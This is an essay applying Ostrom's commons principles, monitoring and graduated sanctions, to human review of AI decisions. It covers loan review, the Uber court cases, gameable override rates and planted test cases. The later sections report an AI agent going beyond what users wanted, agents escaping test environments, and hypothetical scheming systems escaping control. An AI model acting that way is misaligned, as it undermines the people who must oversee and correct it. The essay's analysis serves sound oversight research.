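# Monitoring and graduated sanctions for human oversight of AI when compliance is hard to observe

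## Human oversight as a shared resource, and Ostrom's two rules for protecting one

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means keeping people able to check what an AI system does and overrule it. Laws and company policies often require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can detect and address anomalies. As Naito observes in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), such provisions presuppose that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. They also presuppose that firms will keep paying those reviewers. But a competitor that skips the checks saves money, and outsiders can rarely tell which firms have skipped them.

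Monitoring and graduated sanctions are two ways to hold people to a burdensome rule. Monitoring means checking whether people follow the rule, and graduated sanctions are penalties that start low and rise when violations are repeated, more serious, or both. The best-known research on the two is by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. She studied how villagers who share pastures, canals, forests and fishing grounds keep one another from ruining them.

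### A loan officer and a pile of refusals

A human in the loop is a person who must review an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. At a hypothetical bank, an AI system scores loan applications and recommends refusing some of them. Before a refusal letter goes out, a loan officer, who is the human in the loop, has to open the file and either confirm or reverse the refusal.

Whether the officer protects anyone depends on how they review the files. In meaningful review, the reviewer has the time, knowledge, information and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. Nominal review exists on paper or as a click, with almost no chance of changing anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, describes how a workflow can include a person and still fail because the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical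 way to check the work, or lacks the authority to stop it. A lapse is any case in which required review was missing, nominal or falsely recorded. A bank that dismisses its loan officer commits lapses, and so does a bank that keeps the officer but allows eight seconds per file, though payroll records would reveal only the first problem.

Naito explains those eight seconds with the inequality V × L ≤ C. The number of outputs to review (V) times the minutes each one needs (L) must not exceed the reviewer's available minutes (C). If reviewing a refusal properly takes ten minutes and the officer has 420 minutes a day, the limit is 42 refusals. At 210 refusals a day, the officer can either spend two minutes on each or review a fifth of them properly and accept the rest without a proper look. Patent offices provide some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. Naito reports that when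 examiners win promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

Overload is also hard to detect from the number of errors caught. Suppose the bank issues 1,000 refusals a month, one in twenty is wrong, and the officer catches 80% of the wrong ones. The officer then catches 40 errors and misses 10. If volume doubles with the same staff and the catch rate drops to 40%, the officer catches 40 of 100 wrong refusals and misses 60. The bank still records 40 corrected errors a month, although the number of wrong refusals left uncorrected has risen sixfold.

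Naito also shows that if the reviewing load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity, the load must eventually exceed capacity. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity delays that point by at least 2.6 years, and not much more if hiring is slow. The model is theoretical, and Naito limits it to places where anyone may submit, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Where an institution controls its own caseload, hiring may keep pace. The bank is closer to that case, since it decides how many applications to take and how many officers to employ. If its review has become nominal, the most likely explanation is that somebody decided not to pay for more reviewing capacity.

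### Why competing firms cut review

Suppose there is now a second bank, and each bank chooses whether to keep meaningful review or cut it. The table shows the payoffs, with Bank A's first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

| | Bank B keeps review | Bank B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bank A cuts review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cutting it, because cutting lets A decide faster and lend more cheaply. If B cuts review, A gets 2 by cutting it too and 1 by keeping it, because A would then be paying for officers while losing customers. Each bank does better by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Because they compete, the banks have passed the savings on to customers, and each is left with more wrong refusals, more complaints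 and less public trust. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The same ordering appears in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, where an invented strategy chief at one of two dominant AI platforms must choose between keeping humans in the loop and automating fully. This suggests the story is recognisable, but it isn't evidence that real firms face exactly these payoffs. The assumption that cutting review never later hurts the firm that does it is especially doubtful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) drops this assumption in a race game between two companies. An unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for a safe move, and earns it more in every round whatever the rival does. But each unsafe move adds to the risk that the company loses all its earnings when the race ends. If that delayed loss is large enough, a company can serve its own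 interests better by showing restraint. For the bank the loss is probably small, because the applicant bears most of the damage from a wrong refusal. A penalty for lapses is meant to make the firm bear a loss it would otherwise largely avoid.

The banks could agree to keep review, but the agreement may not hold. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar dilemma among firms that replace workers with AI. Even if all the firms acknowledge that restraint would raise everyone's profits, each firm's best move stays the same. Experiments with people have had better results. Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, describes a laboratory game in which eight people could put tokens into a shared resource. Standard theory predicted that they would put in 64 tokens in total, although 36 would have earned them the most. When they could not communicate, they put in even more than predicted. Once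 they could talk face to face, they earned much more, though nobody could enforce a promise. But they also saw the group's total after every round, so they knew when somebody had cheated and could scold the culprit without knowing who it was. Two banks that promise each other to keep meaningful review have no comparable figure to show whether the promise is being kept.

### In what sense oversight is shared

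Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater. A resource is common-pool if what one person takes is no longer available to others and it is hard to keep people out. A loan officer's time is also used up when someone takes it, but the bank can easily stop anyone else from using it, so it is a private good in Ostrom's classification.

Reviewing capacity is a commons in the strict sense in open-source software projects, where volunteers check contributions from strangers. Baltes et al. (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, describe a tragedy of the commons in which contributors gain from AI output that takes little effort to produce, while reviewers have to check it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) gives the example of cURL, which paid for reports of security flaws for six years and stopped in January 2026. AI-generated reports had reduced the share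 of valid reports to about 5%, and sorting through all the submissions had become unsustainable.

Competing firms share oversight more loosely. They hire from one limited pool of skilled reviewers, and a bank that stops employing junior officers also stops training people whom other banks might later need. More important, a bank that cuts review keeps the savings, while much of the harm falls on applicants wrongly refused and on rivals who now feel pressure to follow. The banks share a standard of conduct, which each can weaken for all of them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds a similar pattern among individual users. Handing work to an AI system without checking it can suit each person and still, in aggregate, degrade the standards of knowledge they all rely on.

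Oversight is a commons by analogy. Researchers have mostly applied Ostrom's principles to other resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, applies them to pooled data, model weights and computing power, which are all easier to count than human attention.

### The two principles and why they belong together

Ostrom and her colleagues spent years collecting and coding case studies of shared resources. She gave up looking for specific rules that the long-lived ones had in common and instead identified broader regularities. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, lists eight of these "design principles". Under the fourth, monitors actively audit both the resource and the behaviour of its users, and they "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators" (the people who take from the resource). Under the fifth, rule-breakers are likely to face "graduated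 sanctions (depending on the seriousness and context of the offense)" from fellow users, officials who answer to those users, or both.

The fifth principle is slightly different in the 2010 version, where sanctions start very low and grow stronger if a user repeatedly breaks a rule. The change may seldom matter in a village, but for a bank whose first known lapse covers ten thousand refusals, it matters a good deal whether the penalty depends on seriousness or repetition.

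Ostrom thought the two principles together solved one problem. Good rules still need enforcing, and in the cases she studied no outside authority was present enough to do it day to day, yet people complied for generations. To explain this, she borrowed the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers. Most taxpayers pay without being forced, but those caught evading face coercion, and people keep paying only while they trust that others pay too, because they don't want to be taken advantage of. Similarly, a farmer will commit to following the water rules, except in emergencies, as long as most other farmers do.

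People who promise to comply only if others do need to know whether others are complying, and monitoring gives them that information. Ostrom pointed out that a villager who patrols and finds no cheating has learned that the others are complying and that it is safe to continue doing the same. Earlier theorists had assumed that such a patrol was wasted effort. If the patrol does find a cheat, the offender learns from a small penalty that people notice cheating and would probably catch others too. A small penalty also lets a neighbour who broke the rules in a bad year return to compliance without resentment. Penalties increase for repeat offenders, who are more dangerous because they undermine everyone else's belief that others are complying. Ostrom (2008), in *Design Principles of Robust Property-Rights Institutions*, admits that the small first penalty puzzled her after fifteen years of research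 on policing. It was often too small to change whether cheating was worthwhile, and she came to see it mainly as information. Other researchers have since tested that interpretation in the field and the laboratory.

Two Japanese villages in Ostrom's 1990 book show how much the enforcement of rules depends on what people believe and what is at stake. In Yamanaka, during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone was sneaking out at night to cut forbidden trees, and nearly everyone knew. Inspectors kept quiet because they trusted that the hardship would pass and that the forest could withstand the cutting, and the commons survived. In Shiwa, during a severe drought, breaching a single dike could do so much harm, and tempted even the guards so strongly, that all the adult men patrolled together every night. Human review of AI includes both kinds of case. A lending system may withstand a few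 careless loan refusals, as the forest withstood the cutting, but one careless approval in a hospital or a power grid could do serious harm, as a breached dike could in Shiwa.

Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" in 1990, and she had picked the cases because they had lasted. Later reviews mostly supported it. Of 33 studies that a colleague coded for the 2008 paper, 73% gave the principles moderate or high support, and a larger review of more than 100 studies found about two-thirds in favour. Most of the 33 also found that monitoring and graduated sanctions were important. But the evidence comes from shared natural resources, and it gives little indication of how well the same two principles would work among competing firms.

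### What made watching cheap

Much of the monitoring in Ostrom's cases took almost no extra effort. On a canal where farmers take turns, the next farmer waits while the current one finishes, so the current farmer cannot run over time and the next cannot start early. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who rotate fishing sites, watch each other the same way. In one Philippine federation of irrigation societies, work teams rebuilt a river dam in adjoining sections, so every team could see the others' progress. Attendance was about 94%, even though the work was unpaid and sometimes dangerous. Where villages did appoint guards, the guards often kept part of the fines.

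Use of the commons was also easy to measure. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, some Swiss villages tied each farmer's grazing share to the number of animals the farmer fed over the winter. Neighbours could check that number by counting the animals. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) lists cheap, verifiable monitoring first among five conditions that make a commons easier to govern, and notes that trees are easier to monitor than fish.

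Loan review, like fish, is hard to monitor. It happens on a screen inside the bank, and the refusal letter reads the same whether the officer spent ten minutes on the file or two seconds. The bank can count clicks and files but not attention, so the numbers it can most easily report are the least informative. Rival banks can't play the part of the waiting farmer, because they don't see the officer's desk and may gain a customer when a good borrower is wrongly refused. Only the officer and a few colleagues see the lapse, and the bank pays their salaries. Two more of the conditions that Dietz and colleagues list, a moderate pace of technological change and dense face-to-face ties among the users, look doubtful for firms racing to adopt AI.

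In Ostrom's account, finding no cheats is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the detection probability, the chance that somebody finds a given lapse and traces it to the firm. Suppose Bank A thinks there is a 50% chance that Bank B has cut its review, and then a year passes with no lapse reported. If the detection probability is 90%, A should now put the chance that B is cutting review at about 9%. If it is 1%, A should still put the chance at just under 50%. In that case, even if A is willing to keep its review as long as B does, it has almost no evidence from the past year that B is doing so.

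### Where the analogy is weak

Even with easier monitoring, banks would still differ from villages. The people in Ostrom's lasting cases had similar wealth and skills, and they expected their grandchildren to farm the same plots beside the same neighbours. A small fine could hurt because a reputation for reliability was so valuable. Large firms can absorb a small fine, and they compete for the same customers, so one firm may benefit from another's trouble. Small groups find it easier to coordinate, an old argument of the economist Mancur Olson that Hila retells, but a handful of banks could just as well coordinate on an undemanding standard of review.

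The most serious difference is that the harm falls on outsiders. Fishers who overfish lose their own fish, and Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, lists this containment of harm within the community of users as a distinguishing feature of local commons. With global resources, large organisations often do most of the damage and outsiders suffer most of it. People refused loans are also outsiders, with no vote on the rules the banks agree among themselves. Taken literally, Ostrom's fourth principle would make auditors answer to the banks, which could all be content with the auditors while review got worse.

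Stern's solution is to make monitoring independent and accountable to "the interested and affected parties". He also kept graduated sanctions on his list for emerging technologies, but warned that they would be harder to apply. His solution seems right for the bank, but the monitor's job is harder than it was in a village. Applicants must trust that the monitor is not protecting the banks. Each bank must also trust that the monitor examines its rivals just as closely, or it won't have the reassurance that Ostrom's system depends on. And as Stern notes, the big users are best placed to observe what they do and have a reason to underreport it, which makes it awkward for a monitor to depend on them for money or essential information. The bank holds the loan files, the record of who opened them and for how long, and the officer's employment contract.

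## How to tell real human review from nominal review

European data protection law already treats real and nominal review differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Because the restriction doesn't apply when a person reviews the decision, firms have a reason to add a reviewer for show. European regulators' joint guidelines therefore forbid firms to avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than "a token gesture". The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) builds on these guidelines.

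### What a reviewer needs

The EU's AI Act covers reviewers' abilities and authority in more detail than the review itself. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, and a firm could satisfy both on paper with a reviewer who never overruled anything.

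Regulators' guidance goes further and sets out what reviewers need. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) polices data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to reduce the risk and not just clear the queue. The EDPS also asks organisations to allow enough time and employ people with enough expertise. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, similarly says that reviewers should have knowledge, experience, authority, independence, a manageable caseload and some influence over senior managers. Both lists cover time, competence, information, authority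 and the willingness to use them, and a reviewer who lacks any one of these can do little with the other four.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. In an EDPS example, a reviewer can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. The Dutch Data Protection Authority therefore declines to specify a number of minutes, though it treats daily quotas as a warning sign. To check competence, it asks whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. The reviewer also needs to understand broadly how the algorithm works, because otherwise they can check a result only by redoing the whole assessment.

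A reviewer who has only the system's inputs will struggle to notice what they leave out. The Dutch authority gives the example of a warehouse algorithm that flags an employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer who can see that the employee was at the dentist. More explanation from the system doesn't always help. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

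Reviewers may have the authority to override an algorithm on paper but not in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Reviewers who do have real authority may still be unwilling to use it. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Its staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but many let them through without proper review because management wanted volume. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests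 first.

A firm can document most of the conditions with training certificates, system permissions and a job description that mentions authority. But these documents can't show that the officer has ever used that authority, and a Dutch court has refused to accept a company's description of its procedure as proof.

### Uber's risk team

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers went to court in Amsterdam to find out why. Their rights depended partly on whether a person had really made the decision. According to a summary by the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber explained that software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team investigated under internal protocols, and two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted, based on this explanation, that the human intervention was meaningful.

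In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's decisions to block drivers permanently were solely automated, because the human reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. Uber maintained that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. But nobody had spoken to the drivers, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. The court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent.

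The appeal court wanted evidence that the reviewers had made a difference in someone's case. A protocol and a rule requiring two signatures don't show this, because both could be in place while two people simply clicked "agree" every time. The court also sensibly expected Uber to provide the evidence, since only Uber could have produced the figures.

Regulators can prove more easily that review was missing altogether than that it was nominal. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automatic deactivations for suspected fraud and low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. A bank whose loan officer reviews decisions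 only nominally would be harder to catch, because a regulator would have to show that the officer's reviews were empty. The ICO (2026) has found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so the problem probably extends well beyond one company.

### Approval and override rates

The easiest evidence to collect is the share of AI outputs that a reviewer approves. External auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As the EDPS acknowledges, the officers may have had good reason to trust the tool, or they may have stopped exercising their own judgement, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

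When bad cases are rare, it is hard to tell real review from nominal review by the approval rate alone. Suppose 1% of cases are bad. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of cases, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. In a sample of 100 cases, the perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing no bad cases and so approving everything too. Over 10,000 cases, a record with no rejections would be strong evidence against the reviewer, but only if the monitor knew from another source that about 1% were bad, and often nobody knows that rate.

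If the reviewer can only confirm or reverse a decision, the override rate is 100% minus the approval rate. It depends on the AI system as well as the reviewer, so when overrides fall from 4% to 1%, the system may have improved or the reviewer may have given up. A high rate isn't necessarily a good sign either, because some people distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithm is more accurate, which the Dutch authority calls algorithmic aversion.

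Both rates are easy to fake. At the bank with 50 wrong refusals in every 1,000, a careful officer reverses 50 refusals, including 40 of the wrong ones. A careless officer whose manager has said that 5% looks healthy reverses every twentieth file and catches two or three of the wrong ones on average. Both have an override rate of 5%. The random reversals cost the bank money because it lends to people it should have refused, but it can limit the losses by reversing refusals only on very small loans. The ICO expects organisations to log the reason for each override. This makes faking overrides more work, although a language model can write plausible reasons in bulk.

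A monitor would learn more from two separate override rates, one for wrong outputs and one for right ones, but this requires knowing which outputs were wrong. As a partial substitute, the Dutch authority suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. If a reviewer agrees with the system on 85% of those cases, but on 99% of similar cases where they see the recommendation first, much of the extra agreement is probably deference.

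### Minutes per case

A monitor can check whether reviewers had enough time by putting a firm's own numbers into Naito's capacity inequality, without opening any files. If five reviewers each work six hours in a day, they have 108,000 seconds between them. If they sign off 10,000 cases that day, they spend an average of 10.8 seconds on each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, they can complete at most 180 a day, so at least 98% of the sign-offs fall short of a proper review.

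Ten seconds spent on a forty-page file is strong evidence that nobody read it, though even ten minutes would be only weak evidence that somebody did. A firm is also likely to dispute how long a case needs, and some cases do take only a few seconds, such as checking that a photograph shows someone driving. A monitor could get a fairer figure by timing experienced officers on the same kind of case without the AI system, then allowing for the work the system actually saves them.

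Headcount and volume are harder to fake than an override rate, because payroll and customer records exist for other purposes. But a bank can still count managers who rarely review anything, or bundle fifty refusals into a batch and record one approval. It can also spread the day's volume over staff who were on leave, though an auditor with the rota would notice.

Software can record how long each file stayed open, which seems like a more direct measure, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A firm can also raise the average time by disabling the "approve" button for the first thirty seconds. The spread of times is more useful than the average, because people who are reading take longer over difficult files. If an officer spends between 30 and 35 seconds on everything from a student overdraft to a farm mortgage, the timer on the button is the likely explanation. A firm that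 knows monitors look at the spread can add random delays to imitate real variation.

### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a known error that a tester puts among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the tester knows the right answer, the result shows whether the reviewer's decision on that case was correct, which approval rates and timings don't show.

At the bank, the tester would create a loan application that clearly deserves approval, with realistic payslips, statements and credit record, and attach an AI recommendation to refuse it. The file would arrive in the officer's queue at an unpredictable time and look like any other. The tester would record whether the officer confirms or reverses the refusal, then withdraw the file before it has any effect. Afterwards, the officer would learn that it was a test and see any error they missed. After enough tests,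 the share of planted errors the officer caught is an estimate of the share of similar real errors they catch.

The tester also has to check how officers handle files where the recommendation is right. Otherwise an officer could get full marks by reversing every recommendation.

Airport security already uses planted cases to test reviewers. A technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable intervals, and screeners get immediate feedback on each hit and miss. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people alert, because attention declines when there is almost never anything to find. Planted cases can therefore improve review as well as measure it. The ICO's list of options that organisations should consider includes a similar method, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives its reviewers misleading information.

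A loan file is harder to forge than an image of a suitcase, because its documents have to agree with one another and a conscientious officer may telephone the fictitious applicant. The most thorough reviewers are therefore the most likely to recognize the test, unless the tester arranges for someone to answer as the applicant. Planted cases also test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An officer might reliably catch a misread payslip and still miss a pattern of discrimination that appears only across hundreds of files.

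A firm that runs its own tests can cheat by planting obvious errors or by revealing which file numbers to watch. Reviewers can also warn one another. The results are much more reliable if someone outside the firm writes the test cases and chooses when they arrive. Some should arrive late in the shift, when reviewers may do much worse.

### 1,053 testers and a dangerous command

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve actions one at a time, which made the user a human in the loop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes an experiment on how well people do this job. The company was about to replace most of the prompts with auto mode, an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

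Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

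| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, which is only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the later figure may also partly reflect who got that far, because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. An overloaded loan officer with 210 refusals a day to review would pass 50 by mid-morning.

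Anthropic's records of real use show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% alone, like any approval rate, proves little. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they apparently do read plans, even if they barely look at the hundredth command.

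The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone guarding their own company's database might check more carefully. Each tester faced one planted command, which is enough to estimate the group's average but not to judge any individual. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check and was arguing for a new default. The planted commands were blatant, the kind that auto mode is meant to block. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

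The exact gap between 13.6% and 89% therefore deserves little weight. But six in seven people approved a plainly dangerous command while they knew somebody was evaluating them, which is harder to explain away.

### Scoring a reviewer on ten planted cases

Judging a particular loan officer takes several planted cases and a pass mark. Suppose there are ten cases and the officer must catch at least three. If the officer catches each one with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of failing is the chance of catching none, one or two:

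P(fail) = (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸

An officer who catches half of all errors fails the test about 5% of the time. One who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, fails about 86% of the time. The table also shows results for other officers and a longer test.

| Share of errors the officer catches | Chance of failing: 10 cases, must catch 3 | Chance of failing: 20 cases, must catch 6 |
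|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 38% | 42% |
| 13.6% | 86% | 96% |
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The longer test better separates the officer who catches half from the one who catches 13.6%. It does little for the officer who catches 30%, because that is the pass mark. Adding cases can't fix this, since someone still has to decide how good a review must be to count. Even the officer who catches 13.6% isn't doing a purely nominal review, since one who never reads a file would catch nothing and fail every time. Real results would also fit the formula less closely, because planted cases differ in difficulty and each officer's performance varies.

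A single failure is weak evidence about the bank. If it employs 20 officers who each catch half of all errors, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one fails the ten-case test. A monitor who treated each failure as a lapse would keep making false findings against firms that complied. If all 20 officers catch only 13.6% of errors, about 17 will fail. The number of failures clearly distinguishes the two banks, so it is a much better basis for a finding than any one officer's score.

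An officer with time to review 42 refusals a day reviews more than 800 a month, so ten planted files would add only about 1% to the work. Writing convincing files would probably take more work than reviewing them.

### If software reviews better than people

Anthropic's figures support an objection to requiring human review. If software catches far more errors than people do, a rule that makes firms keep human reviewers seems to protect the worse safeguard, and enforcing it could do harm. The EDPS warns that relying on a person as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and it uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the operator who takes the blame when the technology fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

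The objection is strong against the kind of review Anthropic tested, in which people face a long stream of prompts that are nearly all harmless. But a rule requiring meaningful review would also forbid that arrangement. A firm could comply by asking people to make fewer decisions and choosing those decisions more carefully. The 39% rejection rate for plans is some evidence that this would work, but users may reject a good plan because they prefer another. Even auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

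At the firm with five reviewers and 10,000 cases a day, software could pick out the 180 most doubtful cases so that each gets ten minutes of review. People could also look beyond individual cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and have the system redesigned or retrained. They judge both by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A bank might do more good by having two officers investigate a sudden rise in refusals in one district than by having them glance at another 4,000 files.

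Nobody looks at the other 9,820 cases, though, and the firm decides which cases count as doubtful. It could save money by setting the threshold so high that almost nothing reaches a person. The Dutch authority's suggestion of mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select would help expose this. Under the GDPR, the unreviewed refusals would also become solely automated decisions, which are lawful only under certain exceptions. British law is now less restrictive. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the recent reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A right of challenge directs review to cases where somebody has complained, which is a sensible way to choose them, but people who don't know that they have grounds to complain get no review.

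Review also has purposes that a test with planted commands doesn't measure. A more accurate fraud detector would have deactivated fewer innocent Uber drivers, but those it did deactivate would still have had nobody to hear their side. The Dutch authority connects human judgement with dignity, and with circumstances that forms don't cover. Reviewers who understand the work can also take over when the system fails. When one AI system checks another, both may have the same blind spots. Auto mode's check originally ran on a Claude model, so the same company had trained the agent and its checker. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the checker so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something, but this wouldn't help if both models had learned the same mistake.

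These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't apply to an officer who has eight seconds per file and no time to hear anyone's side or notice an unusual circumstance. The objection also holds against some rules. Requiring a person to click on every action makes little sense when a task has clear right answers, nobody needs a hearing, and software catches far more errors than people do. A better rule for such tasks would set the share of errors a firm must catch and let the firm choose how. Planted cases can test software as well as people, so a firm that wants to replace its reviewers could give both the same test, as long as someone else writes the cases.

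## Why AI use inside a firm is hard to see

When a firm uses an AI system only for its own work, no customer can notice a lapse. By contrast, the drivers who sued Uber knew they had lost their accounts, and a refused loan applicant gets a letter. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast internal use with a product on the market, which users complain about, researchers test, journalists cover and competitors examine. They argue that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

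A rough calculation shows how much it matters who can notice a lapse. If a lapse affects 10,000 customers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing it and complaining, the chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If only five employees could notice it, and each has a 5% chance of telling anyone outside, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The formula assumes that people act independently. Five colleagues with the same manager probably don't, so the true chance may be below 23%.

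### One instruction, a hundred agents

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take eight hours a day. Software may do some of that checking, but nobody outside the company can see how much.

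Delegation also makes it unclear what a human in the loop should review. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why an experiment failed. The agent starts ten others, and each of those starts ten more. Of these 111 agents, 110 act on instructions that no person wrote, and the engineer may read only one summary. Kwon and Casper point out that when a system can call on other systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint catches the combined risk. Companies also often use internal "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may give them access to code and servers that no customer would get.

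In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry about two outcomes in particular. A company could unknowingly use a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, for AI research, where the system could gain resources and escape control. Or AI could speed up a company's research so much that the company gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders notice. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge how little outsiders know about internal use. They also expected companies to cut back public releases for competitive reasons. That isn't obviously happening, since Google launched four Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026. But outsiders can't tell from frequent releases how long a stronger model has been working inside the company.

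Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up a dedicated board and team to oversee internal use. Before using an advanced system, the company would also give selected government agencies a document describing the system's capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Legislators have since partly adopted these recommendations.

### When internal use starts to count

Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps. The first is unclear scope. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the main public reports they require are due when a company releases a model. Both laws also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". If three engineers try a model in January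 and it writes half the company's code by June, the company largely decides when its use became extensive.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a firm puts into service for its own use, but Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for the exemption, but nobody has tested this. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that, after AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments, some lawyers argued that a research exemption put such testing outside the law's scope.

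Legislators could instead base the duty on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Kwon and Casper note that regulators would then depend on the company's own description. A threshold based on the computing power a system uses would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

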